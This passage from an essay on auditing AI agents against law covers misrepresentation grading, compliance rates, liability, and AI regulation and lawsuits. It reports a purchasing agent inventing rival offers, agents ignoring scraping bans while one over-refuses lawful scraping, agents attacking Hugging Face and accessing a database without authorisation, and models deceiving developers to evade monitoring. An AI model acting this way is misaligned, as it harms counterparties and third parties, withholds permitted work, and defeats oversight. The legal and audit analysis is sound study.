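| Knowledge of falsity, or indifference to truth | The agent had read the files, and its reasoning mentions no real offer | Inferred |
| Intention that the supplier act on it | The same e-mail asks for a lower price | Inferred |
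| Reliance | The simulated supplier cut its price | Stipulated |
| Loss | $4 on each of 5,000 valves, or $20,000 | Stipulated |

The finding of falsity is firmer than it would be in many trials, because the auditors wrote the files and know which offers exist. The last two elements are stipulated, meaning they hold only because of how the auditors set up the scenario. The auditors chose the model that plays the supplier and told it how to bargain. A more suspicious supplier would have asked to see the rival's quotation. The auditors could make the stipulation more realistic by showing the e-mail to experienced salespeople and measuring how many believe it, but still nobody would have relied on the e-mail in a real sale. The $20,000 is a price cut multiplied by a quantity in an invented order.

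So a grader can conclude at most that the e-mail *would* have been deceit if a real supplier had believed it and lost money as a result. She can go further with the Model Penal Code's offence, because the first three rows of the table cover nearly everything it requires. For contract law, O'Keefe and colleagues cite the American rule that a party can cancel a contract if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation induced it to agree and it was justified in relying on the statement. That rule requires reliance, but it doesn't require fraud if the misrepresentation was material. An audit report should therefore specify which rule its graders applied.

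### From transcripts to a rate

Once the graders have judged every transcript, the auditor has to combine their judgments, and a simple count of violations can mislead. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six AI agents to scrape (automatically copy) the landing pages of popular websites. Of these websites, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in a file of instructions for automated visitors, and 269 did not. An agent violated the prohibition if it fetched ordinary content from one of the 1,626, regardless of what it knew about the terms.

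When told only to scrape, five of the six agents almost never complied with the prohibition, and the other, Grok, complied 11% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 40.1% of the time when told to respect the terms, and 83.6% when the researchers pasted the terms into its instructions. When they told it to *ignore* the terms, its compliance rose to 99.7%. But it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the websites that had no prohibition, so it was probably reacting to the wording of the request rather than the websites' rules.

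An agent that refused every request would have had a perfect compliance score. A test of lawfulness therefore needs some cases in which the conduct is lawful. For the purchasing agent, some scenarios should include a genuine rival offer, so the auditor can check whether the agent still uses it to bargain.

The *ScrapeBench* results also show why it matters to specify the facts. American courts often refuse to enforce a website's terms against a visitor who had no notice of them, so an agent that never opened the terms may not have broken a contract. The agents given the pasted terms certainly had notice, and most complied far more often. Imperial and colleagues also found that compliance stayed low even when agents looked up the terms themselves, which is harder to excuse.

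In the purchasing agent's audit, 8,000 of the 10,000 negotiations were ordinary, and 4 of them contained a false statement. In the other 2,000, the agent was under pressure from a tight budget or a deadline, and 26 contained one. The rates are therefore 0.05% and 1.3%. To predict what will happen in real use, the auditor weights each rate by the share of real negotiations of that kind. If 1% of a million real negotiations are under pressure, the expected number of false statements is

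990,000 × 0.0005 + 10,000 × 0.013 = 495 + 130 = 625

If 20% are under pressure, it is

800,000 × 0.0005 + 200,000 × 0.013 = 400 + 2,600 = 3,000

A company that rarely puts its agent under pressure can therefore expect about a fifth as many false statements as one that often does. But the lower figure is less certain, because it depends mostly on the rate in ordinary negotiations, which is based on only four transcripts. Even if the runs were independent, those four would be compatible with a true rate from about 140 to 1,280 per million ordinary negotiations. An auditor advising the first company should run many more ordinary negotiations.

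"Pressure" may also be too broad a category. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing chatbots, which had to follow a regulation. Under identical conditions, the compliance rates of the most and least compliant models differed by 46 percentage points. Financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and information about how peers had fared each caused large failures, but models differed in which kind of pressure affected them most. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted how compliant a model would be.

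The purchasing agent's 26 false statements could follow a similar pattern. If 500 of the 2,000 negotiations involved a demanding manager and all 26 false statements came from those, the rate would be 5.2% with a demanding manager and too low to detect under the other kinds of pressure. A company with demanding managers would need to know the higher rate.

### Which negotiations count, and how much?

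The law of misrepresentation defines a wrongful statement, but it does not specify which negotiations a test should include, how much worse one false statement is than another, or how many false statements are too many.

The company can largely use its own records to decide which negotiations to include. Those records will be less reliable if suppliers change tactics once they learn they are dealing with an AI agent.

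Severity is harder to measure. Courts measure the harm from a false statement mostly in money, but an auditor who weighted each statement by the supplier's likely loss would miss other serious harms. If the agent falsely claims that the company has a licence to handle a dangerous chemical, the supplier could be paid in full while the lie puts people's lives at risk. Maximum sentences in criminal law give the auditor a rough ranking of offences, but she can't use them to work out how many invented offers are as bad as one false claim about a licence. It would be better to report such different acts separately than to add them up.

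The hardest choice is the tolerated rate.

### No violations at all

A tolerated rate of zero matches the way courts treat individual lies, but if it were the standard for a tendency, developers could improve their chances of passing by testing less. An agent with a true rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of getting through 100 test negotiations without a false statement, and practically no chance of getting through 10,000.

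A standard of zero violations would also reward agents that avoid violations by refusing lawful work, as Claude did in the scraping test. For at least some laws, O'Keefe and colleagues do not think an agent should be barred from every action it predicts may be unlawful, partly because it is often hard to predict how a law applies. A standard of zero makes more sense for deciding when to investigate grave acts. If an agent helps to conceal a violent crime even once in testing, the developer should find out why before releasing the agent.

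### Weighing precautions against losses

American negligence law offers a way to calculate how much care is enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if

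B < P × L

Suppose an employee can check the agent's e-mails in a negotiation for $5 and will catch every false statement, and each false statement would cost a supplier $5,000 on average. In the company where 1% of negotiations are under pressure, the expected loss per negotiation is 0.000625 × $5,000, or about $3.13. This is less than the cost of checking, so the company would not be careless to leave all its negotiations unchecked. The company where 20% are under pressure uses the same agent and has the same audit report, but its expected loss per negotiation is $15, so leaving them unchecked would be careless.

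Both companies could do better by checking only the negotiations under pressure, where the expected loss is $65. The remaining negotiations would have a rate of 500 false statements per million and an expected loss of $2.50 each. Under Hand's formula, the companies may tolerate that rate as long as checking costs more than $2.50. An auditor who uses the formula therefore doesn't have to choose a tolerated rate in advance, because the rate depends on which precautions are worth their cost. It falls as precautions become cheaper.

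The main weakness of this approach is that Hand's formula was made for accidents. No court would excuse a deliberate lie because preventing it would have cost more than the victim lost. An auditor who applies the formula is judging whether the company takes reasonable care in using the agent, rather than whether the agent's statements are deceitful. This may well be the more useful question, since a court could hold the company liable but not the agent. It also fits the view of Ayres and Balkin, who compare a badly designed AI program to a defective product and would weigh its risks against its usefulness. But a report should not present the answer as a finding about deceit.

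### Comparison with a competent human

Another possibility is to accept the rate a competent human buyer would have. Hernandez Delgado says the right human comparison is a "generally law-abiding professional" who occasionally breaks a rule, not a flawless citizen.

Two of the tests included human participants. Hui and colleagues found that people and AI agents chose copyrighted pictures about equally often when the instructions didn't mention copyright. When told to respect intellectual property, the agents were much more likely than the people to choose a protected picture. In *ScrapeBench*, 180 participants complied with the prohibitions about as often as the AI agents, but refused much more often when scraping was allowed. The participants in the copyright test had no legal training, so they are a better guide to what ordinary people do than to what a competent professional would do.

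The comparison also depends on the mix of situations. Suppose, using invented figures, that experienced human buyers make false statements in 0.02% of ordinary negotiations and 2% of those under pressure. They would then be more honest than the agent in ordinary negotiations and less honest under pressure. In a company where 1% of negotiations were under pressure, they would make 398 false statements per million negotiations, compared with the agent's 625, so the agent would fail the comparison. In a company where 20% were, they would make 4,160, compared with the agent's 3,000, so the agent would pass.

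Even a reliable estimate of how often human buyers lie would not settle what the law should tolerate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owner of two tugboats liable for not giving them working radios, although few owners supplied them at the time. He reasoned that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, a supplier can sue a buyer who invents a rival offer even if most buyers do the same. Human honesty is probably more useful as a minimum standard, because an agent that lies more often than the people it replaces makes suppliers worse off, and a company would need a good reason to use it.

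### Is the verdict still a legal one?

A critic might accept every step up to the count of false statements and still deny that a verdict based on that count is a legal one. The law of misrepresentation prohibits each false statement and sets no acceptable number per million. Whether the agent passes depends on the auditor's choice of the mix of situations, the severity weights and the tolerated rate, so two auditors could agree about every transcript and every point of law and still reach opposite verdicts.

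This is a particular problem for legal alignment because much of its appeal comes from the legitimacy of law. Kolt and colleagues prefer legal rules to principles written by companies because, in a democracy, public institutions make the rules openly and are accountable for them. A tolerated rate picked by a company's auditor has no such backing, so if she reports that the agent "meets the legal standard", she is claiming the law's authority for her own judgment.

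The best reply is that public officials routinely turn strict prohibitions into tolerated rates. American law counts food as adulterated if it contains any "filthy" substance, yet the Food and Drug Administration publishes levels below which it generally takes no action. For peanut butter, the level is an average of 30 insect fragments per 100 grams. Courts and regulators have also had to decide how many truck wheels may break and how likely a fatal aircraft fault may be. Judges fill gaps in the law too. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that a court must balance competing interests when existing rules and precedents do not settle a case. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow an agent to be used in some high-stakes roles only if it reached a minimum score on a test of compliance, and a public body could set that score.

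This reply is convincing when a legislature, regulator or court sets the rate, because each has the authority to do so and the public can challenge its decision. It doesn't justify an auditor setting the rate herself. The comparison with food is also imperfect, since insect fragments get into peanut butter by accident and rarely hurt anyone. A government might find it awkward to announce that 500 lies per million negotiations are acceptable. It could avoid saying so by making the rate part of the company's duty of care. The company would have to keep its agent's false statements below 500 per million negotiations, and each deceived supplier could still sue. The rules on food are similar, since a manufacturer that stays below the published levels can still be punished for insanitary conditions.

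Until someone with authority sets a tolerated rate, the auditor can describe the agent's conduct in legal terms. She can report that it made false statements to obtain a lower price in 0.05% of ordinary negotiations and 1.3% of those under pressure, and that these statements match the conduct that a named offence prohibits. If she adds that the agent passed, she should state the tolerated rate she used and why she chose it.

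## When is liability after harm enough, and when are checks before release needed?

If a company had to repay every supplier that its AI purchasing agent deceived, it would have a financial reason to filter the agent's e-mails, without any official having to examine the agent first. Economists treat liability partly as a way to discourage carelessness, because people who expect to pay for harm take that into account before they act. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety rules that officials set in advance, and names four factors that determine which works better.

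### Shavell's four factors

The first factor is who knows more about the risk. Liability has the advantage when the people who run an activity understand its dangers and the cost of precautions better than officials do, because they can then choose the precautions that suit their case. AI developers know how they trained a model, what their tests found and what each safeguard costs. But their knowledge has gaps. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A regulator can also learn some of what developers know by requiring them to hand over their test results.

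Shavell's second factor is whether the injurer could pay for the harm. A company can pay no more than it has, so liability gives it little reason to care whether it causes a loss of ten times its assets or a hundred times. The law professor Gabriel Weil, writing in the magazine Noema, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value that American agencies use to assess safety rules, the damages would be $10 trillion, which is more than any AI developer could pay.

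The third factor is that injurers may escape suit. A supplier who believes a lie about a rival offer has no reason to sue. In the earlier example, a filter would save suppliers about $1.35 million a year and cost the company $100,000 in delays, plus the expense of running it. If only one in ten deceived suppliers finds out and recovers its loss, the filter saves the company just $135,000 a year in damages, so the company will not use it if running it costs more than $35,000 a year. For frontier models (the most capable ones), the difficulty is more often showing which company's model did the damage.

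The last factor is administrative cost. Courts act only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to examine careful and careless companies alike. If thousands of companies deployed purchasing agents, officials would spend most of their time on agents that never do much harm. But only a handful of developers build frontier models, and each releases a few a year, so examining them all is affordable. Delay is probably a bigger drawback than the expense, since customers have to wait for a useful model while someone checks it.

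In Shavell's analysis, liability is generally favoured when private parties know more about the risks than regulators do, and by its low administrative costs. Regulation is favoured when those who cause harm may be unable to pay for all of it or may escape being sued. He thought societies had, broadly, chosen rationally between the two. By his criteria, liability suits most of what a purchasing agent can do wrong, provided suppliers can discover its lies, but it is much less suitable for a model that might help to start an epidemic.

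### A precaution that liability does not pay for

The effect of limited assets is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets plans a release that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A precaution costing $30 million would halve that chance. This would reduce the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, so society would gain $20 million after paying for the precaution.

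The developer can lose at most its $1 billion, so its expected loss is 1% × $1 billion = $10 million. The precaution would cost $30 million but reduce that expected loss by only $5 million, so a developer that cared only about money would release the model without the precaution. These figures assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took the precaution would usually owe nothing, so it would save the full $10 million, which is still less than the $30 million cost.

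More generally, if d is the reduction in the chance of harm, L the size of the harm, W the developer's wealth and q the chance that victims successfully sue, the precaution is worth this much to the developer:

q × d × (the smaller of L and W)

If victims were certain to sue successfully (q = 1), the developer would need assets of at least $6 billion before the precaution paid for itself. If victims had only a 50% chance of suing successfully, even a developer that could pay the whole $10 billion would refuse the precaution, because it would save only $25 million, less than the precaution costs. Several frontier developers are much richer than the one in this example, but the same problem arises for them when the harm is larger.

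A regulator could order the precaution if it knew that the precaution existed and worked. If it knew less than the developer, it might order the wrong precaution, or one that the developer's model didn't need. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care when officials lack knowledge and injurers can escape paying. Either can be better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one. The legal minimum can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the prospect of lawsuits gives companies with unusually high risks a reason to do more than the minimum.

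### Damages for what might have happened

Weil would rather reform liability law than rely mainly on regulators. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes a new use of punitive damages, which courts normally add to compensation to punish malicious or reckless conduct. When a model causes a harm small enough for its developer to pay for, the court would add a sum for the much larger harm that the same conduct had risked. The developer would thus pay for the risk of a catastrophe even though none had happened. His summary for a general audience, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, combines this proposal with strict liability. Victims would not have to prove malice to obtain the extra damages.

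A simplified version of the calculation divides the expected harm that the developer could never pay for, U, by the chance of the smaller incident, p:

punitive damages = U / p

Suppose the release in the example also had a 20% chance of causing a $10 million incident through the same weakness, and that the precaution would also halve this chance. The developer could not pay $9 billion of the larger harm, so U is 1% × $9 billion = $90 million. If the small incident occurred, the court would award $90 million ÷ 0.2 = $450 million on top of the $10 million in compensation. The precaution would now save the developer an expected 10% × $460 million = $46 million on small incidents, plus the original $5 million on the large one. The developer would spend $30 million to save $51 million, the same amount the precaution saves society.

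An actual injury would bring the case to court, but nearly all of the $460 million would depend on a far worse one that never occurred. The judge or jury would have to decide how likely that worse injury had been, which depends on what the model tends to do, in which situations, and how well the developer's safeguards work. A court would be doing much the same job as an alignment auditor, with one real incident to start from.

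One objection is that such punitive damages may be unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court has held that due process limits punitive damages, and said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. The award in the example is 45 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the case, who would include most victims of a catastrophe.

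The best precedent on the other side is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a fraud that had cost the victim $19,000, partly because the scheme could have cost far more if it had succeeded. But TXO had acted in bad faith, whereas Weil would charge developers who had not. A legislature could improve the proposal's chances by publishing the formula in advance and describing the payment as a charge for risk instead of a punishment, though no court has ruled on such a law.

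Another objection is that courts cannot estimate these risks. In the example, the award would be $45 million if the jury believed an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, but $2.25 billion, more than twice what the developer has, if it believed one who said 5%. Experts on AI disagree at least this widely. Someone can take the catastrophic risk seriously and still doubt that a jury can put a number on it, although Weil says in his summary that most objections come from people who doubt either the risk or the political prospects of his plan. A better reply is that a regulator deciding whether to allow a release has to estimate the same risk earlier, before any incident has provided evidence.

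The objection about warning signs is more specific to this plan. Developers would want to prevent the small incidents that lead to large awards, but the cheapest way to do so might not reduce the catastrophic risk. Suppose a $5 million filter would cut the chance of the small incident from 20% to 2% without affecting the large one. If the award stayed at $450 million, the filter would save the developer about $83 million but reduce expected harm by only $1.8 million. It would also prevent most of the incidents that might have alerted people to the danger.

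Weil accepts that this could be a problem. He proposes that the formula give heavy weight to an elasticity, the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls for each 1% reduction in the small harm. The original precaution halves both, so its elasticity is 1 and the full award would apply. The filter's elasticity is zero. Punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

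This removes much of the bad incentive but requires another difficult estimate. It also means the plan can do little about a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller, related harms, since there may be no small case in which to charge the developer. An example is a catastrophe caused by a model that behaves well until it has a real chance to take control. This weakens Weil's argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), which disputes the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil argues that developing frontier AI puts other people at risk and that liability makes the developer bear the cost, but liability can do this only for risks that become apparent before a catastrophe.

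### Can insurers do the checking?

Weil's plan also requires developers to carry liability insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would outline requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of limited assets. If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be about $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it, so the developer would gain by taking the precaution.

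An insurer can lower a developer's premium for taking a precaution only if the insurer can tell whether the precaution is in place and how well it works. Otherwise, it will charge careful and careless developers the same, and the premium will give them no incentive to take care. Insurers would therefore need something like an alignment audit before a release, and they could lose money if the audit were inaccurate. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the think tank CSIS describes how, when this works well, companies adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and the practices become cheaper and more standard as they spread.

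Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some insurers have excluded certain kinds of AI-related incidents from their policies. But Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies cover AI losses without mentioning them, and cyber insurance, which also began small, is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

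The comparison with cyber insurance is convincing for ordinary losses such as the purchasing agent's. Insurers can pay for these losses because there are many of them and most happen at different times. The comparison is less reassuring for a fault that every copy of a model shares, and even less so for a catastrophe. Anthropic warned investors, in a securities filing quoted in a lawsuit against the company, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

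Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many scholars overlook the insurance potential victims already have when they favour strict liability for companies that sell AI. They favour it because an opaque system makes negligence hard to prove. But health insurance pays for many injuries whoever caused them, so if AI companies also had to insure against all of those injuries, people would pay twice for some of the same protection. Strict liability might make AI safer and still leave potential victims worse off, if they valued the extra safety less than the extra cost of insurance.

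How much liability duplicates victims' own insurance depends on the harm. This duplication could be a strong objection to liability where an AI system causes bodily injuries, which health insurance covers. A supplier probably has no insurance against a buyer's lies about a rival offer, so liability would duplicate little. Losses from a catastrophe would exceed both the victims' insurance and the developer's.

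### The European Union's rules on propensities

While this debate continues, the European Union's AI Act already puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to fulfil these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

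The Code lists model propensities as a source of systemic risk, separately from capabilities. These propensities include misalignment with human intentions, harmful resistance to having goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems. They also include "lawlessness", which roughly means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. An auditor who grades the purchasing agent against the law of misrepresentation is measuring something very close to lawlessness.

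Companies that have signed the Code must set criteria in advance for how much risk they will accept, assess the model against them, and release it only if the risk is acceptable. They must also send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. The developer makes the judgment itself, using criteria that it largely chose, and it judges the overall risk rather than the model's tendencies alone. A model with a measurable tendency to break the law could therefore pass if its developer had good reason to trust the safeguards around it.

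The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far the Commission has used these powers more to make inquiries than to issue decisions. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations.

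Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. Any rule that takes effect at release has this weakness, because testing before release can also harm people.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and release a report summarising their assessments with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15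 days.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretences, if a human had committed it. The purchasing agent's invented offers might well count as theft by false pretences. But a lie that costs a supplier $20,000 is far below the $1 billion threshold, and the agent's many separate lies would not count as one incident.

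Because the definition includes the phrase "if a human had committed it", officials don't have to decide whether a model can have a guilty mind in law. The phrase doesn't define what would count as the model's intention, so a developer that takes the definition seriously still needs a test for that. In practice, the size of the harm will probably matter more than the exact name of the crime.

SB 53 also requires a developer to report an incident if a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. There is an exception for deception in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, such as a honeypot, although the developer may have to take the result into account in its published assessment. Without this exception, a company that tested more would have more to report. But if an agent's conduct in a test was the best available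 warning, the exception could hide it.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have required a judgment about whether a model's risk was unreasonable, which a court could have reviewed. The governor and legislators then agreed to drop the ban and replace most of the text with provisions close to California's. The final version sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, 72 hours, and creates an office to oversee developers.

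| Law | Duties before harm | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Assess propensities as a source of risk; judge whether the overall risk is acceptable | The developer, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; publish assessments; report incidents | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reporting | The developer |

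Both American laws require assessment and disclosure, but not a finding that the model is safe. Fines are modest. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not persuade a developer to buy the $30 million precaution in the worked example. Disclosure may have more effect indirectly, because it gives insurers, customers and future claimants some of what the developer knows. The federal government asks for less. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 under which companies are to commission outside safety checks, but according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), it has no compulsory timetable or penalty.

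### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best each had on that day. None of these laws does that. EconoTimes reports that the nonprofits also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems direct research into more capable systems on their own.

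The Irreplaceable Education Fund's lawsuit, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on a broad California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. The nonprofits also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes as harm to public health and enjoyment. Public nuisance cases have traditionally concerned things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California courts can accept such a diversion as the loss a private claimant must show.

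An injunction can prevent future harm, but the possibility of serious harm is not enough to get one. To win a permanent injunction, the nonprofits would have to prove at trial that the companies are breaking the law and are likely to continue. If they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply until the trial, a California judge would consider how likely they were to win, and would compare the harm they would face without the order with the harm it would do to the companies. A strong case on one of these points can make up for a weaker case on the other.

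Federal courts, which are not hearing this case, have a stricter test. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. It also found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the groups' interests even if harm was likely. A 1% chance of a $10 billion harm would have trouble passing that test, even though the expected loss is $100 million, because a judge may reject the claim as unlikely before considering the size of the harm.

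As evidence, the nonprofits cite past incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

The incidents are better evidence for an injunction, because a judge can find that they occurred and ask whether they will recur. But they support a narrower order than the one the nonprofits want, since a company could prevent many such incidents by cutting its test systems off from the internet, as OpenAI later did. Amodei's estimate covers AI as a whole, including what other developers and governments do, so it does not show how much danger would come from any one defendant's next model, or how much of that danger the order would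 remove.

The proposed order would also restrict models based on their capabilities, regardless of their tendencies. It would forbid a new model that was slightly more capable and far more honest than the last, but allow a less capable one that lied constantly. The nonprofits could answer that nobody can yet measure tendencies reliably enough to use them, and that greater capability makes any bad tendency more dangerous. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but the judge would still need a way to decide which of two models is more capable, and developers can disagree about that too.

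No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, and no court had ruled. Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 28 September it asked a court in Highlands County to halt the company's development of new models, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state would allow development with safeguards from an outside party. Claims Journal reported in November that the motion was still pending. OpenAI had meanwhile said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. California sued on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). Its suit focuses on how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, and alleges that the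 company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Of the orders claimants have requested, this one comes closest to requiring an alignment audit. It would put the burden of proof on the developer, as licensing does, and a judge would have to decide whose values count, which tests are good enough and how often a model may fail them. The state consumer protection laws behind these suits were not written for such decisions, so a judge who wanted to grant the order would probably have to appoint an expert or leave the details to an outside monitor.

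## What happens to audit findings when harm leads to a lawsuit?

Most people who sue an AI company sue over an injury that has already happened, so an audit report becomes evidence in a dispute about one event. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads an expired licence and assures a chemical supplier that the factory may store a flammable solvent. The factory no longer has the fire equipment that a licence would require. The solvent catches fire during unloading, and the supplier's driver is severely burned. She sues the company that deployed the agent, and her lawyers obtain the audit report. It shows that two of the 30 false statements in the 10,000 simulated negotiations were about expired licences.

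### What a finding can help to prove

In a negligence claim, the driver has to show that the company could have foreseen this kind of harm. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects AI developers to answer that the exact chain of events was too novel or obscure to predict. He argues that this reasoning puts responsibility in the wrong place.

Courts have often rejected similar arguments. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but held the defendant liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. Likewise, the driver doesn't need to explain why the agent misread the licence if the company knew that it sometimes did.

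It is harder to say how closely the audit finding has to match the injury. If the auditors had only seen the model invent price offers, the company could argue that a lie about price gave no warning of a fire. Federal judge Richard Seeborg touched on this issue when he let a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a related state case. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in another case, about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. An audit could show that a company knew how often its model went on helping users who described such plans, though not that the company knew of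 any one user's plan.

Some AI errors may be so strange that no test would have suggested them. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper on this "foreseeability gap", proposes basing liability on why the system failed. This would require developers to keep good records of how they built it.

An audit report is useful evidence of what a company knew because it has a date and a list of recipients. *The Foreseeability Paradox* would make this knowledge central by asking whether each company behaved responsibly given what it knew about the system's tendencies. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that knew of a risk may have to pay punitive damages as well as compensation.

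If the driver sues the developer over a defective design, she needs to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. An audit helps her do this if it compared two versions of the agent. Suppose the auditors had also tested a version that had to quote a licence's expiry date, and it made no licence errors in 10,000 negotiations, compared with two for the first version. This would be weak evidence that the second version was better, because if the versions were equally good, both errors would still fall in the first version a quarter of the time. Testing a few thousand negotiations about licences would provide much stronger evidence than testing another 10,000 general ones.

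The report may also show that the testing was careless, for example if the auditors ran no negotiations about dangerous goods or the managers released the agent before the results arrived. Without the report, a claimant might struggle to find an expert to say so. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the people who understand these systems have worked for the leading developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access.

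### Did the company's lapse cause this injury?

The agent's e-mail is on file, so the driver doesn't need the audit to prove what the agent wrote. She still has to prove that the supplier relied on the e-mail and that the fire would not have happened if the company had taken proper care. She can't prove either from the audit's rate of 0.3%.

The last step is difficult when the lapse was a failure to test. Weil argues that a claimant would have to show what the missing test would have revealed and that the developer would have acted on it. Suppose the agent misreads licences in one negotiation in 1,000, and the company ran no test but would have fixed the fault if it had seen a single case. A test of 500 independent negotiations would have had a 39% chance of revealing a case, so the claimant could not show that testing would probably have prevented the fire. With 2,000 negotiations, the chance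 rises to 86%, which would be enough to show this. The claim therefore depends on how large a test a careful company would have run.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Medical evidence could not establish whether the normal dose would also have harmed her. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that an overdose is wrongful because it makes such harm more likely, so when the harm occurs, a court may infer that the overdose caused it.

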